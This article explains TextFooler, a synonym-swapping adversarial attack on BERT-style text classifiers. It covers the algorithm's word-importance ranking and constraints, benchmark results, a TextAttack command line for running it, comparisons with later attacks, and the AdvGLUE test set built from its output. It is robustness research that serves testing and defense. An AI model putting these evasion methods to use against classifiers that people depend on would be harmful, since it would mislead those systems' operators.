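# TextFooler as a baseline for testing the robustness of language models

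## What TextFooler does and how it is run

TextFooler is an algorithm that makes text classifiers err by replacing a few words in their input with near-synonyms. Di Jin and Peter Szolovits of MIT, Joey Tianyi Zhou of the Singapore research agency A\*STAR, and Zhijing Jin of the University of Hong Kong published it in 2019. It has since become a common way to test the robustness of language models, meaning how well they keep giving right answers when the wording of their input changes slightly.

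A text classifier gives a passage one label from a fixed list. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news items into World, Sports, Business and Science/Technology. Textual entailment is the same kind of task with two sentences as input. The classifier labels whether the second sentence, the hypothesis, follows from the first, the premise, conflicts with it, or does neither. For the premise "A child with wet hair is holding a butterfly decorated beach ball" and the hypothesis "The child is at the beach", the right label is "neutral", meaning neither. In 2019 the strongest systems for such tasks used BERT, a language model that Google had trained on large amounts of text and that others could train further on labeled examples of their own task.

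An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong although its correct label has not changed. Research on adversarial examples began with images, where an attacker can change every pixel by an amount too small to see. Any change to text is visible, because even the smallest alters a character or word. In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) therefore require instead that people still give the altered text the same label, find that it means the same, and find it natural and grammatical.

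One of their examples is a negative review of a film whose characters, "cast in impossibly contrived situations", are "totally estranged from reality". TextFooler replaced "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", and a classifier changed its rating of the review from negative to positive. Jin said in MIT News' *Hey Alexa! Sorry I fooled you* that the system could test any language model that does classification, and that anyone who wants to build a defense has to study the attacks first.

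TextFooler is a black-box attack. The attacker knows nothing about the target model's architecture, parameters or training data, but can send it texts and see the predicted label and the confidence score for each label. TextFooler relies heavily on these scores because it uses small drops in confidence to choose its changes to the text. A service that returned only labels would give it very little information for making those choices.

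### The algorithm

The attack starts by finding out which words the model's answer depends on. It deletes each word in turn, sends the shortened text to the model and records how the confidence changes. Write F_y(s) for the model's confidence in the true label y on the original text s, and s′ for the text with one word missing. If the predicted label stays the same, the importance of the missing word is

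F_y(s) − F_y(s′)

If the deletion flips the prediction from y to some other label z, the rise in confidence in z counts too:

[F_y(s) − F_y(s′)] + [F_z(s′) − F_z(s)]

In an invented example, a classifier with two labels gives a review 0.99 for "positive", the true label, and 0.01 for "negative". Deleting the word "superb" changes the scores to 0.40 and 0.60, which flips the label. The importance score for "superb" is the 0.59 drop in "positive" plus the 0.59 rise in "negative", or 1.18. If the deletion had lowered "positive" only to 0.60, the label would have stayed the same and the importance score would be 0.39. Adding the rise in "negative" only when the label flips moves words that can flip it on their own to the top of the ranking.

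TextFooler sorts the words by this score to get the word importance ranking, then removes stop words such as "the" and "in", because replacing them tends to break the grammar. The list of excluded words also includes "not", "no" and "never", so the attack cannot simply replace a negation.

It then works down the ranking from the top. For each word it does the following:

1. It looks up the 50 nearest neighbors of the word among counter-fitted embeddings and keeps those above a minimum similarity. Embeddings are vectors that stand for words. Ordinary ones put words close together if they turn up in similar contexts, which can make neighbors of "good" and "bad". Counter-fitting adjusts the vectors so that synonyms lie close together and antonyms far apart.
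2. It discards candidates with a different part of speech from the original word.
3. It puts each remaining candidate into the text and estimates whether the meaning has survived. For this it uses the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), a model that turns a sentence into a vector, and rejects the candidate if the vectors before and after the swap are too far apart.
4. It sends the surviving versions to the target model. If one or more of them flip the prediction, TextFooler returns the one with the highest USE similarity and stops. If none does, it keeps the candidate that lowers confidence in the true label the most, provided that this is an improvement, and goes on to the next word.

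The search is greedy, taking the best swap available at each word and never revisiting it. If it reaches the end of the ranking without changing the model's prediction, the attack on that text has failed. A failure does not prove that no adversarial example exists, because an untried combination of the same candidate words might have worked.

### Results against BERT

Jin and colleagues attacked models on five classification datasets and two entailment datasets, using 1,000 randomly chosen examples from any test set larger than that. BERT's results are below. After-attack accuracy is the share of texts that the model classified correctly and on which the attack then failed.

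| Dataset | Average words | Accuracy before (%) | After-attack accuracy (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR (movie review sentences) | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 16.7 | 166 |
| IMDB (full movie reviews) | 215 | 90.9 | 13.6 | 6.1 | 1,134 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 152 | 95.6 | 6.8 | 12.8 | 743 |
| AG News (topics) | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 22.0 | 357 |
| Fake News (articles) | 885 | 97.8 | 19.3 | 11.7 | 4,403 |
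| SNLI (entailment) | 8 | 89.4 | 4.0 | 18.5 | 60 |
| MultiNLI (entailment, matched genres) | 11 | 85.1 | 9.6 | 15.2 | 78 |

These are large drops, though slightly smaller than the paper's introduction claims. It says accuracy "always" fell below 10%, but BERT's stayed above that on four of the five classification datasets. Older networks did worse than BERT. The accuracy of a word-based LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time, fell from 89.8% to 0.3% on IMDB, with 5.1% of the words changed.

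To test how much the importance ranking contributes, Jin and colleagues removed it and let the attack choose which words to replace at random, while holding the share of changed words constant. BERT's accuracy on MR then fell only to 68.3%, against 11.5% with the ranking. Its accuracy was 80.8% on AG News and 59.2% on SNLI. Even this control is harsher than ordinary rewording, because the attack still picked whichever synonym did the most damage. So BERT was robust to most near-synonyms in most places. TextFooler measures something close to the worst case, and its after-attack accuracy does not estimate how a model would do on casual paraphrases.

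TextFooler's adversarial examples also work mainly against the model they were made for. BERT correctly classified 87.9% of the altered IMDB reviews that had caused the LSTM to make errors. The attack transferred better on SNLI, where BERT scored 67.7% on examples made against InferSent, an older entailment model.

### Human ratings and known errors

If an attack changes what a text means, the result is not an adversarial example, even if the model's accuracy falls. Jin and colleagues had human judges rate 100 altered MR sentences, made against the LSTM, and 100 altered SNLI pairs, made against BERT, with two judges for each task. On a five-point scale for grammar, the MR originals scored 4.22 and the altered versions 4.01. The judges' labels for original and altered texts agreed 92% of the time on MR and 85% on SNLI. The judges also rated similarity of meaning as 1 for similar, 0.5 for ambiguous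 or 0 for dissimilar, and the averages were 0.91 on MR and 0.86 on SNLI.

These marks are good, but they come from very few judges, and another version of the same work reports much lower ones. *TextFool*, an undated draft by Jin, Jin and colleagues, has automatic results that match the 2019 paper's to the decimal, but its altered texts score 3.31 for grammar on MR and 3.91 on SNLI, and 0.67 and 0.59 respectively for similarity of meaning. Its judges chose the correct label for 68% of the original SNLI pairs and only 51% of the altered ones. Since the attack results are identical, the 2019 paper's higher marks probably reflect different judging or a different sample, not a better attack. People in later studies also judged TextFooler's output less favorably than the 2019 judges did.

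The TextFooler paper lists three kinds of error. The attack can replace a word with a synonym for the wrong sense, as when a man who "shows" the ransom money comes to "testify" it. It can also break the grammar, as when "is biking" becomes "is motorcycle". Finally, a swap that is harmless in one task can change the right answer in another. For example, the premise that a kid with a red hat is running entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running". A model that changes its answer from entailment to neutral after this swap is correct, but the change still counts as a successful attack. Each such case wrongly lowers the after-attack accuracy.

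### TextAttack and the TextFooler recipe

Most people who run TextFooler today do not need the original code. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) introduced a Python library that rebuilt 16 published attacks, including TextFooler, from shared parts. Di Jin, who led the original TextFooler work, is also a co-author of that paper.

TextAttack splits every attack into four components. The goal function defines success, which for TextFooler means any wrong label. The transformation proposes changes, which for TextFooler means swapping a word for one of its 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbors. Constraints are the rules a changed text must satisfy to count as valid. TextFooler uses the word-similarity threshold, the part-of-speech filter, the USE check, and bans on changing stop words and on changing the same word twice. In entailment tasks, another constraint protects the premise,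 so the attack edits only the hypothesis. The search method decides which words to replace, in what order and with which candidates. TextFooler uses a greedy search that follows the importance ranking from the top. Researchers can change one component and keep the rest, for instance by running TextFooler's swaps and constraints with a different search.

A ready-made combination of components is an attack recipe. TextAttack's *Generating adversarial examples for NLP models* gives the command for running TextFooler on a BERT model trained on MR:

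`textattack attack --recipe textfooler --model bert-base-uncased-mr --num-examples 100`

To attack their own model, users write a small wrapper around it. The wrapper only has to accept a list of texts and return a list of predictions, as Morris, Yoo and Qi (2020) explain in a companion paper also titled *TextAttack*.

The output includes the attack success rate and the after-attack accuracy, which are easy to confuse. TextAttack's *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes a run on 200 examples. The model got 43 wrong before any attack, which left 157 to attack, and 128 of those attacks succeeded. The attack success rate is therefore 128/157, or 81.5%. The after-attack accuracy is 29/200, or 14.5%, because the model still got 29 of the 200 examples right. The success rate leaves out texts that the model already got wrong, so two models with the same success rate can have different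 after-attack accuracies.

Morris and colleagues compared the recipe's results with the original ones. For BERT they found:

| Dataset | Success rate, reported (%) | Success rate, TextAttack (%) | Words changed, reported (%) | Words changed, TextAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.7 | 88.7 | 16.7 | 18.7 |
| AG News | 86.7 | 79.5 | 22.0 | 23.5 |
| IMDB | 85.0 | 100.0 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| SNLI | 95.5 | 96.3 | 18.5 | 7.2 |

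TextAttack's success rates on MR and SNLI are close to those in the 2019 paper, but its rate on AG News is seven points lower and its rate on IMDB is fifteen points higher. The IMDB run used only 100 reviews, but a sample of that size would almost never give a perfect score if the true rate were 85%. The more likely cause is that the TextAttack runs used different trained copies of BERT from those in the 2019 paper. Two BERT models with the same design and similar accuracy can evidently differ by several points under the same attack, so a gap between a new result and one copied from an older paper may come from the models.

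The SNLI figures for changed words, 18.5% from Jin and colleagues and 7.2% from TextAttack, probably differ because the two versions change about the same number of words but divide by different totals. Jin and colleagues give the average SNLI text as 8 words, which is the length of a hypothesis alone, while TextAttack counts the words of the premise and hypothesis together. Changing 18.5% of 8 words means changing about 1.5 words, which is 7.2% of a text of about 21 words. That length is close to those of the two SNLI pairs that Jin and colleagues print as examples, which have 23 and 18 words with the premise included.

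### Where the code departs from the paper

The TextFooler paper describes a somewhat different attack from the one that produced its results. Notes in the source code of TextAttack's TextFooler recipe record the main differences.

Jin and colleagues' paper sets the minimum cosine similarity between a word and its substitute at 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The released code and the recipe both use 0.5, which allows substitutes that the stated threshold would exclude. The recipe's part-of-speech filter is also looser, since it allows nouns and verbs to replace each other, as in a swap like "biking" for "motorcycle".

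The released code also differs from the paper in how it ranks words by importance. The paper measures a word's importance by deleting it, but a user pointed out on GitHub that the code replaces it with a placeholder for unknown words. The reply was that both methods had been tried and the difference was "not obvious". The *TextFool* draft describes the placeholder method, so the description seems to have changed between versions while the code did not. TextAttack's recipe follows the paper and deletes the word.

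The sentence check measures the angle θ, in radians, between the two USE vectors. Angular similarity is normally 1 − θ/π, which runs from 1 for vectors in the same direction to 0 for vectors in opposite directions. The released code leaves out the division by π and requires 1 − θ to be at least 0.5, so θ can be at most 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees (a cosine of at least 0.878). This makes the check much stricter, because with the division, the same threshold would allow angles up to 90 degrees and reject almost nothing. TextAttack does divide by π, so its recipe needs a threshold of 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.841, to get the same 29-degree limit.

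The check is strict for a single swap, but small shifts can add up over several. It compares each new version with the text just before that swap, which may already contain substitutions, and not with the original. (The paper is inconsistent on this point, since its prose describes a comparison with the source text while its pseudocode uses the current altered one.) In a text of exactly 15 words, two swaps could move the vector as much as 1 radian from its starting point, and three could move it as much as 1.5 radians, or 86 degrees, even though every swap passed the check. Real swaps will rarely all shift the vector in the same direction, but the check does nothing to prevent it. Against BERT, the original attack changed about three words in an average MR sentence and nine or ten in an average AG News item, which is enough for shifts to accumulate.

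The check also covers only a window of 15 words around the swap. This makes it more sensitive in a long review, where hundreds of unchanged words could otherwise mask a bad substitute. But the recipe skips the check for texts of fewer than 15 words. MR sentences average 20 words, so many will fall below the limit and be subject only to the word-similarity threshold and the part-of-speech filter. Jin and colleagues illustrate the value of the sentence check with two MR sentences, in one of which it replaces a nonsensical "melrose mise" with the more sensible "melrose spot". These sentences have only eight and seven words, so the recipe would not run the check on either.

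In entailment tasks, the limit's effect depends on what counts as the text. The average SNLI hypothesis has 8 words, well under the limit. But TextAttack applies the limit to the premise and hypothesis together, so it skips the check for a hypothesis of that length only if the premise has six words or fewer. When the check does run, its window may include part of the premise. The attack never changes the premise, so those identical words tend to make the two versions look more similar than the hypotheses are.

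## Comparing other attacks with TextFooler

Researchers who propose a new attack on text classifiers usually compare it with TextFooler by reporting the target model's accuracy under each attack. Like TextFooler, most of these attacks rank the words in a text and then replace them one at a time. They differ in how they rank the words, where they get substitutes and which substitutes they accept. A new attack often changes several of these at once, in which case a lower accuracy does not show which change caused it.

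### PWWS

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced PWWS, a contemporary of TextFooler. PWWS takes substitutes from WordNet, a large database of English words and their synonyms. It can also replace the name of a person or place with another name of the same type, which is a looser change than swapping in a synonym.

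Before changing anything, PWWS tries every substitute for every word in the original text. For word i it keeps the substitute that lowers confidence in the true label the most, and records that drop as ΔP_i. It also measures the word's saliency S_i, which is the drop in confidence when a marker for an unknown word takes its place. The word's priority is

softmax(S)_i × ΔP_i

where softmax converts the saliencies of all the words into positive weights that add up to 1. PWWS then makes the chosen swaps in order of priority until the label changes. The weights vary less than the formula might suggest. A word with saliency 0.5 gets only about 1.65 times the weight of a word with saliency 0, so ΔP usually decides the order.

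TextFooler ranks a word by how much the model relies on it, so a word can rank high even if none of its synonyms would lower the model's confidence in the correct label. PWWS ranks such a word low, but it must first query the model with every synonym.

Ren and colleagues compared PWWS with four simpler attacks, but not with TextFooler. All four used WordNet synonyms, so the comparison was mostly about which words to replace and in what order. On IMDB, PWWS cut the accuracy of an LSTM from 84.9% to 2.0% while changing 3.4% of the words. Ranking words by saliency alone cut accuracy to 3.9% and changed 4.7% of the words.

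*A Context Aware Approach for Generating Natural Language Attacks* (Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi, 2020) lists PWWS and TextFooler side by side. For an LSTM on IMDB, it gives 2.0% accuracy after PWWS and 0.3% after TextFooler. These figures are not a direct comparison because they come from the two attacks' original papers, which used different LSTMs, one with a starting accuracy of 84.9% and the other 89.8%.

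In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran a more controlled comparison of PWWS's word ranking and TextFooler's, which ranks words by deletion. They tested both with the same substitutes, constraints and target models, in 15 combinations. PWWS's ranking had a higher success rate in all 15, by a median of 2.4 percentage points, but it always needed more queries. For BERT on Yelp with WordNet synonyms, PWWS's ranking succeeded on 58.2% of texts with 395 queries per success, while deletion succeeded on 54.3% with 238.

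They also tried a plain greedy search, which has no ranking and tests every possible swap in the text at each step. It did slightly better than PWWS on average, and on short texts it usually needed fewer queries. So PWWS's ranking finds more adversarial examples than TextFooler's, but someone willing to run the extra queries may do better without a ranking.

### BERT-Attack and BAE

TextFooler chooses substitutes for a word from the same 50 neighbors wherever the word occurs. Two attacks from 2020 instead use BERT, which can generate substitutes that fit a particular sentence because it was trained largely to predict hidden words from their context.

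*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) feeds the whole sentence to BERT and takes its top predictions at each position as candidate substitutes. It leaves the original word visible because if "cat" were hidden in "I like the cat", "dog" would fit just as well. It omits TextFooler's part-of-speech filter and the sentence-similarity check on every swap, although it removes antonyms on sentiment tasks. It also saves queries by accepting the first substitute that flips the label, whereas TextFooler tests every candidate for a word.

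These are the results against BERT classifiers, with TextFooler's figure first in each pair:

| Text attacked | After-attack accuracy (%) | Words changed (%) | Queries per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 13.6 / 11.4 | 6.1 / 4.4 | 1,134 / 454 |
| AG News | 12.5 / 10.6 | 22.0 / 15.4 | 357 / 213 |
| Fake News | 19.3 / 15.5 | 11.7 / 1.1 | 4,403 / 1,558 |
| SNLI hypotheses | 4.0 / 7.4 | 18.5 / 12.4 | 60 / 16 |
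| SNLI premises | 20.8 / 16.1 | 33.4 / 9.3 | 142 / 30 |
| MultiNLI hypotheses (matched genres) | 9.6 / 7.9 | 15.2 / 8.8 | 78 / 19 |

Li and colleagues used the same test samples as Jin and colleagues, and the two teams' classifiers had the same accuracy before the attack, so both teams probably attacked the same trained copies of BERT. On IMDB and AG News, BERT-Attack lowered accuracy only about two points further than TextFooler, but it changed considerably fewer words and made considerably fewer queries. On IMDB it took 16.0 seconds per review, compared with 42.4 for TextFooler. TextFooler was stronger on SNLI hypotheses, which average eight words. Li and colleagues suspect that such short texts give BERT too little context.

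Three judges gave BERT-Attack's altered IMDB reviews 3.9 out of 5 for meaning and 3.7 for grammar, close to the originals' 4.1 and 3.9. They did not rate any of TextFooler's output, so these scores do not help to rank the two attacks.

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) hides the word before taking BERT's predictions. This could turn "the food was good" into "the food was bad", so BAE checks each candidate with USE and requires replacements to have the same part of speech. BAE can also insert words. Its four modes are to only replace words, only insert them, do either at each position, or replace a word and then insert another beside it.

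TextFooler reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy on MR to 30.74%. BAE reduced it to 44.05% by only replacing words, 32.05% by only inserting them, and 19.21% by replacing and then inserting. BAE's replace-only mode ranks words by deletion and chooses among candidates much as TextFooler does, so comparing the two mainly tests their sources of substitutes. TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy more than the replace-only mode did on six of the seven datasets. Garg and Ramakrishnan suggest that substitutes predicted by BERT may not much affect a classifier built from the same BERT. Replacing and then inserting lowered accuracy more than TextFooler did on all seven datasets, but TextFooler cannot insert words.

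BAE's output did look more natural. Three annotators scored texts from 1, for certainly adversarial, to 5, for certainly original. These are the averages on two of the datasets:

| Text | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.26 | 4.35 |
| TextFooler | 3.17 | 3.41 |
| BAE, replace only | 3.91 | 3.89 |
| BAE, replace and insert | 3.71 | 3.76 |

The annotators saw only successful attacks, which may have raised the scores of the replace-only mode, because a weaker attack succeeds mostly on texts that need little change. But the mode that both replaces and inserts words was stronger than TextFooler and still scored higher, so this cannot fully explain the difference.

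TextFooler left BERT with 30.74% accuracy on MR in Garg and Ramakrishnan's tests but only 11.5% in Jin and colleagues' tests, although the two classifiers were about equally accurate before the attack. The most likely cause is a stricter similarity check. The average USE similarity between original and altered MR sentences was 0.90 in the BAE paper and only 0.65 in Jin and colleagues' results. Garg and Ramakrishnan mention a minimum similarity of 0.8, and if they applied it to TextFooler too, it would have ruled out many of the original attack's successes. Every mode of BAE would look weaker than TextFooler if compared against the 11.5% figure.

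### Better search or looser constraints

Jin and colleagues' own comparisons also involve attacks with different constraints. They reported that TextFooler succeeded on 99.7% of IMDB reviews against an LSTM, compared with 97.0% for a genetic attack published by Moustafa Alzantot and colleagues in 2018. A genetic attack keeps a population of altered copies of the text. In each round, it combines the copies that lower the model's confidence most, then changes another word in each result. The 2018 attack required a word similarity of at least 0.75, while TextFooler's code accepts 0.5.

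*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) separated the two effects by using TextAttack to run both searches under the same constraints, on 1,000 MR sentences with BERT as the target. The paper made this comparison once with TextFooler's constraints and once with a much stricter set, called TFAdjusted.

| Constraints | Search | Success rate (%) | Queries per text |
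|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Greedy (TextFooler) | 91.1 | 77 |
| TextFooler | Genetic | 95.0 | 3,226 |
| TFAdjusted | Greedy (TextFooler) | 10.6 | 27 |
| TFAdjusted | Genetic | 12.0 | 4,432 |

The genetic search had a higher success rate than TextFooler's search under both sets of constraints, so TextFooler's higher published success rate came from its looser constraints, not a better search. TextFooler's search is still more practical because, under TextFooler's own constraints, its success rate is four points lower but it uses about one fortieth of the queries. The differences in success rate between the searches are small compared with the effect of the stricter constraints, which lowered each search's success rate by more than 80 points.

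The choice of search method can matter more when there are many valid substitutes. If a text has W words with T substitutes each, there are (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions of it. Ten words with five substitutes each give about 60 million, so every practical search leaves most of them untested. Yoo and colleagues tried beam search, which keeps several promising versions at each step instead of one. With substitutes from HowNet, a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning, beam search succeeded against BERT on 81.2% of MR sentences and deletion ranking on 53.6%. With counter-fitted neighbors and a word-similarity threshold of 0.9, their success rates were only 21.8% and 17.0%, respectively.

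Under those strict constraints, replacing words in random order worked as well as ranking them by importance first, with 17.6% success. Jin and colleagues had found TextFooler far weaker without its ranking, but they held the share of changed words constant, so an attack that began with unimportant words ran out of changes. Yoo and colleagues let the search continue through the whole text, so it eventually reached the important words. The ranking's main benefit is to find those words early, which reduces the number of changes.

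### How many of the successes are valid?

Loosening the constraints is harmful because the extra examples do not reliably keep the meaning of the originals. Morris and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), whether the changes between two passages "preserve the original meaning". TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the proposed minimum of 4, at which people on average agree that the meaning is preserved. In half of TextFooler's examples, a grammar checker also found more errors in the altered text than in the original.

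TFAdjusted is their attempt to reach that minimum. It keeps TextFooler's search but raises the minimum word similarity to 0.9 and requires a sentence similarity of 0.98, measured with a version of BERT instead of USE. It also rejects any swap that introduces an error the grammar checker detects. They used crowd workers' ratings to choose both thresholds. The average rating for preserved meaning on MR rose from 3.37 to 4.18, but the success rate fell from 86.6% to 10.6%. (The 86.6% matches the rate implied by Jin and colleagues' published accuracies, so it probably comes from the original attack, while the 91.1% in the table above comes from a new run.) The word threshold caused most of the drop. TFAdjusted succeeded on 52.9% of sentences without it, compared with 28.7% without the sentence threshold.

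These ratings are much less favorable than those in the TextFooler paper, where judges gave altered MR sentences 0.91 out of 1 for similarity. On the same scale, Morris and colleagues' 3.37 is about 0.59. The wording of the question may explain much of the gap. Jin and colleagues asked how similar two sentences were, and people tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if one changed word reverses the meaning. Morris and colleagues asked about the changes themselves and highlighted them.

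However, they did not publish a test of the two wordings on the same examples. The studies also differed in that Jin and colleagues used two university-educated volunteers and examples made against an LSTM, while Morris and colleagues collected ten crowd ratings for each example made against BERT. The question about preserved meaning is better for judging whether an adversarial example is valid.

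Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) assessed TextFooler more positively in *Elephant in the Room*. They compared it with five white-box attacks, which have access to the target model's internals. They tuned the attacks to leave the model with roughly the same accuracy, such as 90%, 80% or 70% on Yelp reviews, then compared the quality of the altered text. Human raters judged whether each altered review was a good paraphrase, how natural it sounded and what sentiment it expressed. TextFooler generally did best on these criteria. At the lowest accuracy level, raters found its reviews slightly more natural than the originals.

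This is more consistent with the score of 3.28 than it appears. Several of the other attacks adapt methods from image attacks and often produce nonsense, so TextFooler did not have to be very good to rank best of the six. Xu and colleagues also limited TextFooler to changing between one and seven words and rated it at levels where the classifier still got at least 70% of reviews right. At those levels, its successes came from the texts that were easiest to attack. Even so, they found that all the attacks sacrificed some of the original sentiment for strength, and described this as a way to "cheat".

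When Xu and colleagues tested examples from three attacks on a separate BERT classifier, TextFooler's were also the least likely to fool it. TextFooler often stops when the attacked model's scores for the two labels are nearly equal, so a different model can easily still predict the original label. This poor transfer does not make TextFooler a weaker test of the model it attacks.

TFAdjusted's low success rate probably makes valid adversarial examples look rarer than they are, because it applies the same fixed thresholds to every sentence and task. Morris and colleagues print ten attacks on MR sentences, and TFAdjusted fails on nine of them. Some of TextFooler's successes among these are clearly invalid, such as when it changes "hardly memorable" to "just memorable" or a "powerful" story to a "pompous" one. But in another, it changes a "passable date film" to a "presentable date film" and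 the prediction flips from negative to positive. Most readers would give both versions the same label, yet TFAdjusted finds no adversarial example for that sentence.

Neither 10.6% nor 86.6% is the share of MR sentences with a valid adversarial example. The higher figure includes many altered texts whose meaning has changed. The lower figure excludes valid swaps that fall below the thresholds, and it may include some invalid examples, since individual ratings can be low even when the average is 4.18. Measuring the actual share would require human judgments of individual examples, not just averages for each attack.

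### TextFooler as a current baseline

Researchers still use TextFooler to generate test examples and as a standard that new attacks aim to beat. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (*Computational Linguistics*, 2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras chose it as one of four widely used attacks, along with BAE, the 2018 genetic attack and an attack that introduces misspellings. They asked people to rate how strongly each sentence appeared to be the work of a computer. Earlier studies had mostly collected yes-or-no answers, which hide large differences between examples. In one example, the misspelling attack only changes "graced" to "gaced", which could be a typing error. In the same sentence, TextFooler changes "realism" to "lifelike" and "teen comedies" to "childish comedies", which is much harder to explain as a human error.

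Tonni and colleagues also trained a model on the ratings to predict how suspicious a text will seem. An attack can use the model's score as another constraint to avoid the most conspicuous swaps. The score doesn't measure whether the meaning is preserved, since a text can read naturally and still mean the opposite of the original.

In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) name TextFooler among the strong earlier attacks but object that it uses the same fixed procedure against every model. Their attack learns from the target model's responses which substitutes work on that classifier. During training, it is rewarded for lowering confidence in the true label and for keeping USE similarity high. On textual entailment, it left BERT classifiers with about 2% accuracy within 20 queries per text. TextFooler's published result on SNLI is 4.0% accuracy with 60 queries.

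The two results measure different things. RL-ATTACK can replace any token, including punctuation, with any other token in BERT's vocabulary. In one example, it replaces the final period of a hypothesis with the letter "g", so that "people." becomes "peopleg", and the prediction changes from entailment to neutral. This is a weakness in the classifier, but TextFooler's constraints would never permit the change. The 20 queries also exclude those RL-ATTACK used in training. Chen and colleagues rightly argue that training takes few resources if the attacker has an offline copy of the target model, but an attacker who must pay for each query to somebody else's service would have to count the training queries too.

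### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Researchers comparing two attacks need to run both on the same trained copy of the target model and the same test texts. To show that a new search is better, they should also run it with the older attack's substitutes and constraints, as Yoo and colleagues recommend. If the claim is that new substitutes are better, they should keep the search the same and have people judge the results.

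Running attack recipes with their default settings does not ensure a like-for-like comparison. TextAttack's recipe for PWWS prevents changes to stop words and repeated changes to the same word, but unlike the TextFooler recipe, it has no sentence-similarity check. A higher success rate for PWWS could therefore come from its use of WordNet, its word ranking or the missing check.

Both attacks also need the same query limit. On Yelp and MR, Yoo and colleagues found that searches that use a word ranking do better than slower searches when the limit is low, but the slower searches overtake them as it rises. If an attack trains on the target model, its training queries should be included in the total or listed in a separate column.

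When people rate the output of two attacks, the same judges should answer the same question about both. They should rate only texts on which both attacks succeeded, which is how Yoo and colleagues chose examples for their automatic measures of quality. Otherwise the stronger attack gets lower ratings partly because it also succeeds on harder texts, where it has to change more words.

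## Building a benchmark from TextFooler's output

Researchers can run TextFooler once against a few models, save the altered texts and use them as a fixed test set for every later model. Testing a later model then takes only one query per text, and it works on a chatbot that returns words without confidence scores. Every model gets the same texts, and people can check the labels in advance, which researchers rarely do when they run a new attack on each model.

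A fixed benchmark can miss weaknesses that the original target models did not have, so a model may score well on it and still fail under a fresh attack. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, found that an attack with preset kinds of edits fooled GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B at most 1.15% of the time, while one that rewrote each text in response to the model's answers succeeded 47% to 100% of the time, depending on the task and model.

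### The construction of AdvGLUE

The main fixed test set with TextFooler examples is AdvGLUE. To build it, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, drew on 14 attack methods and five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English-language tests. The tasks are:

- SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative
- QQP, which asks whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same
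- QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question
- RTE and MNLI (also called MultiNLI), which are textual entailment tasks

TextFooler represents attacks that choose substitute words by embedding similarity, and it supplies 431 of the 4,978 test items. BERT-Attack represents attacks that use context. Other attacks introduce typos, rearrange sentences or add distracting text. The set also includes examples written by people.

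TextFooler's examples went through four steps:

1. Wang and colleagues attacked three surrogates, meaning models that stand in for the ones the benchmark will later test. These were BERT, its successor RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. The source texts came from GLUE's public development sets. The minimum word similarity was 0.8 for sentiment and 0.7 for the other tasks, stricter than the 0.5 in TextFooler's released code.
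2. They kept an example made against one surrogate only if it also fooled the other two.
3. They dropped examples with more than 15% of the words changed. This is a tight limit for TextFooler, whose average on both MR and MultiNLI was above 15% in Jin and colleagues' tests against BERT.
4. Five crowd workers labeled each remaining example. It stayed in if at least four agreed and their label matched the original one. To qualify, workers first had to label 20 ordinary GLUE examples and get at least 85% right.

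The test set is hidden, so researchers must submit a model to have it scored. About a tenth of the examples form a development set that anyone can download.

### What the filters removed

On SST-2, TextFooler succeeded on 95.38% of the sentences that the surrogates had classified correctly. Only 8.97% still counted as successes after filtering, so the filters discarded about 91% of the successful examples. On MNLI the success rate fell from 61.50% to 1.55%, a loss of more than 97%. This is what happened to the successful examples:

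| Outcome | SST-2 (%) | MNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Removed: did not fool all three surrogates | 63.56 | 43.15 |
| Removed: more than 15% of words changed | 11.06 | 45.94 |
| Removed: fewer than four of five workers agreed | 10.56 | 6.38 |
| Removed: workers agreed on a different label | 5.43 | 2.08 |
| Kept | 9.38 | 2.45 |

The paper's breakdown of its filtering does not support the claim in its abstract that around 90% of the examples from most attacks either change the meaning or mislead people. It reports that automatic filters removed 60–80% of examples across attacks, for poor transfer or too many changed words, before any person saw them. For TextFooler, the filters removed 75% on SST-2 and 89% on MNLI. Many of those examples may have been valid, since a swap that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can still preserve the meaning.

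Crowd workers still rejected 63% of the TextFooler examples they saw on SST-2 and 78% on MNLI. These rates cannot be applied to TextFooler's whole output, because the workers saw only examples that had passed the automatic filters. The transfer filter probably favors invalid examples, because all three surrogates should change their answer if a swap really does turn a positive review negative. The word limit probably favors valid ones, because it removes the most heavily altered texts. Some rejections also reflect source texts that were already hard to label. In a check on 100 unaltered examples per task, the workers' majority vote differed from the official label on 5% of SST-2 sentences and 15% of MNLI pairs.

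Typos survived the process better than synonyms on MNLI. TextBugger, which uses typos, had a success rate of 8.94% after filtering, nearly six times TextFooler's. Readers can usually tell what a misspelled word should be, whereas a near-synonym can change whether one sentence follows from another.

### Scores in 2021

Wang and colleagues trained each model on the ordinary GLUE data and then tested it on AdvGLUE. These are the accuracies on the TextFooler items, averaged over the five tasks:

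| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| BERT-large | 42.02 |
| ELECTRA-large | 43.07 |
| RoBERTa-large | 56.54 |
| T5-large | 60.04 |
| DeBERTa-large | 65.07 |
| ALBERT-XXLarge | 66.71 |
| RoBERTa with SMART | 62.93 |
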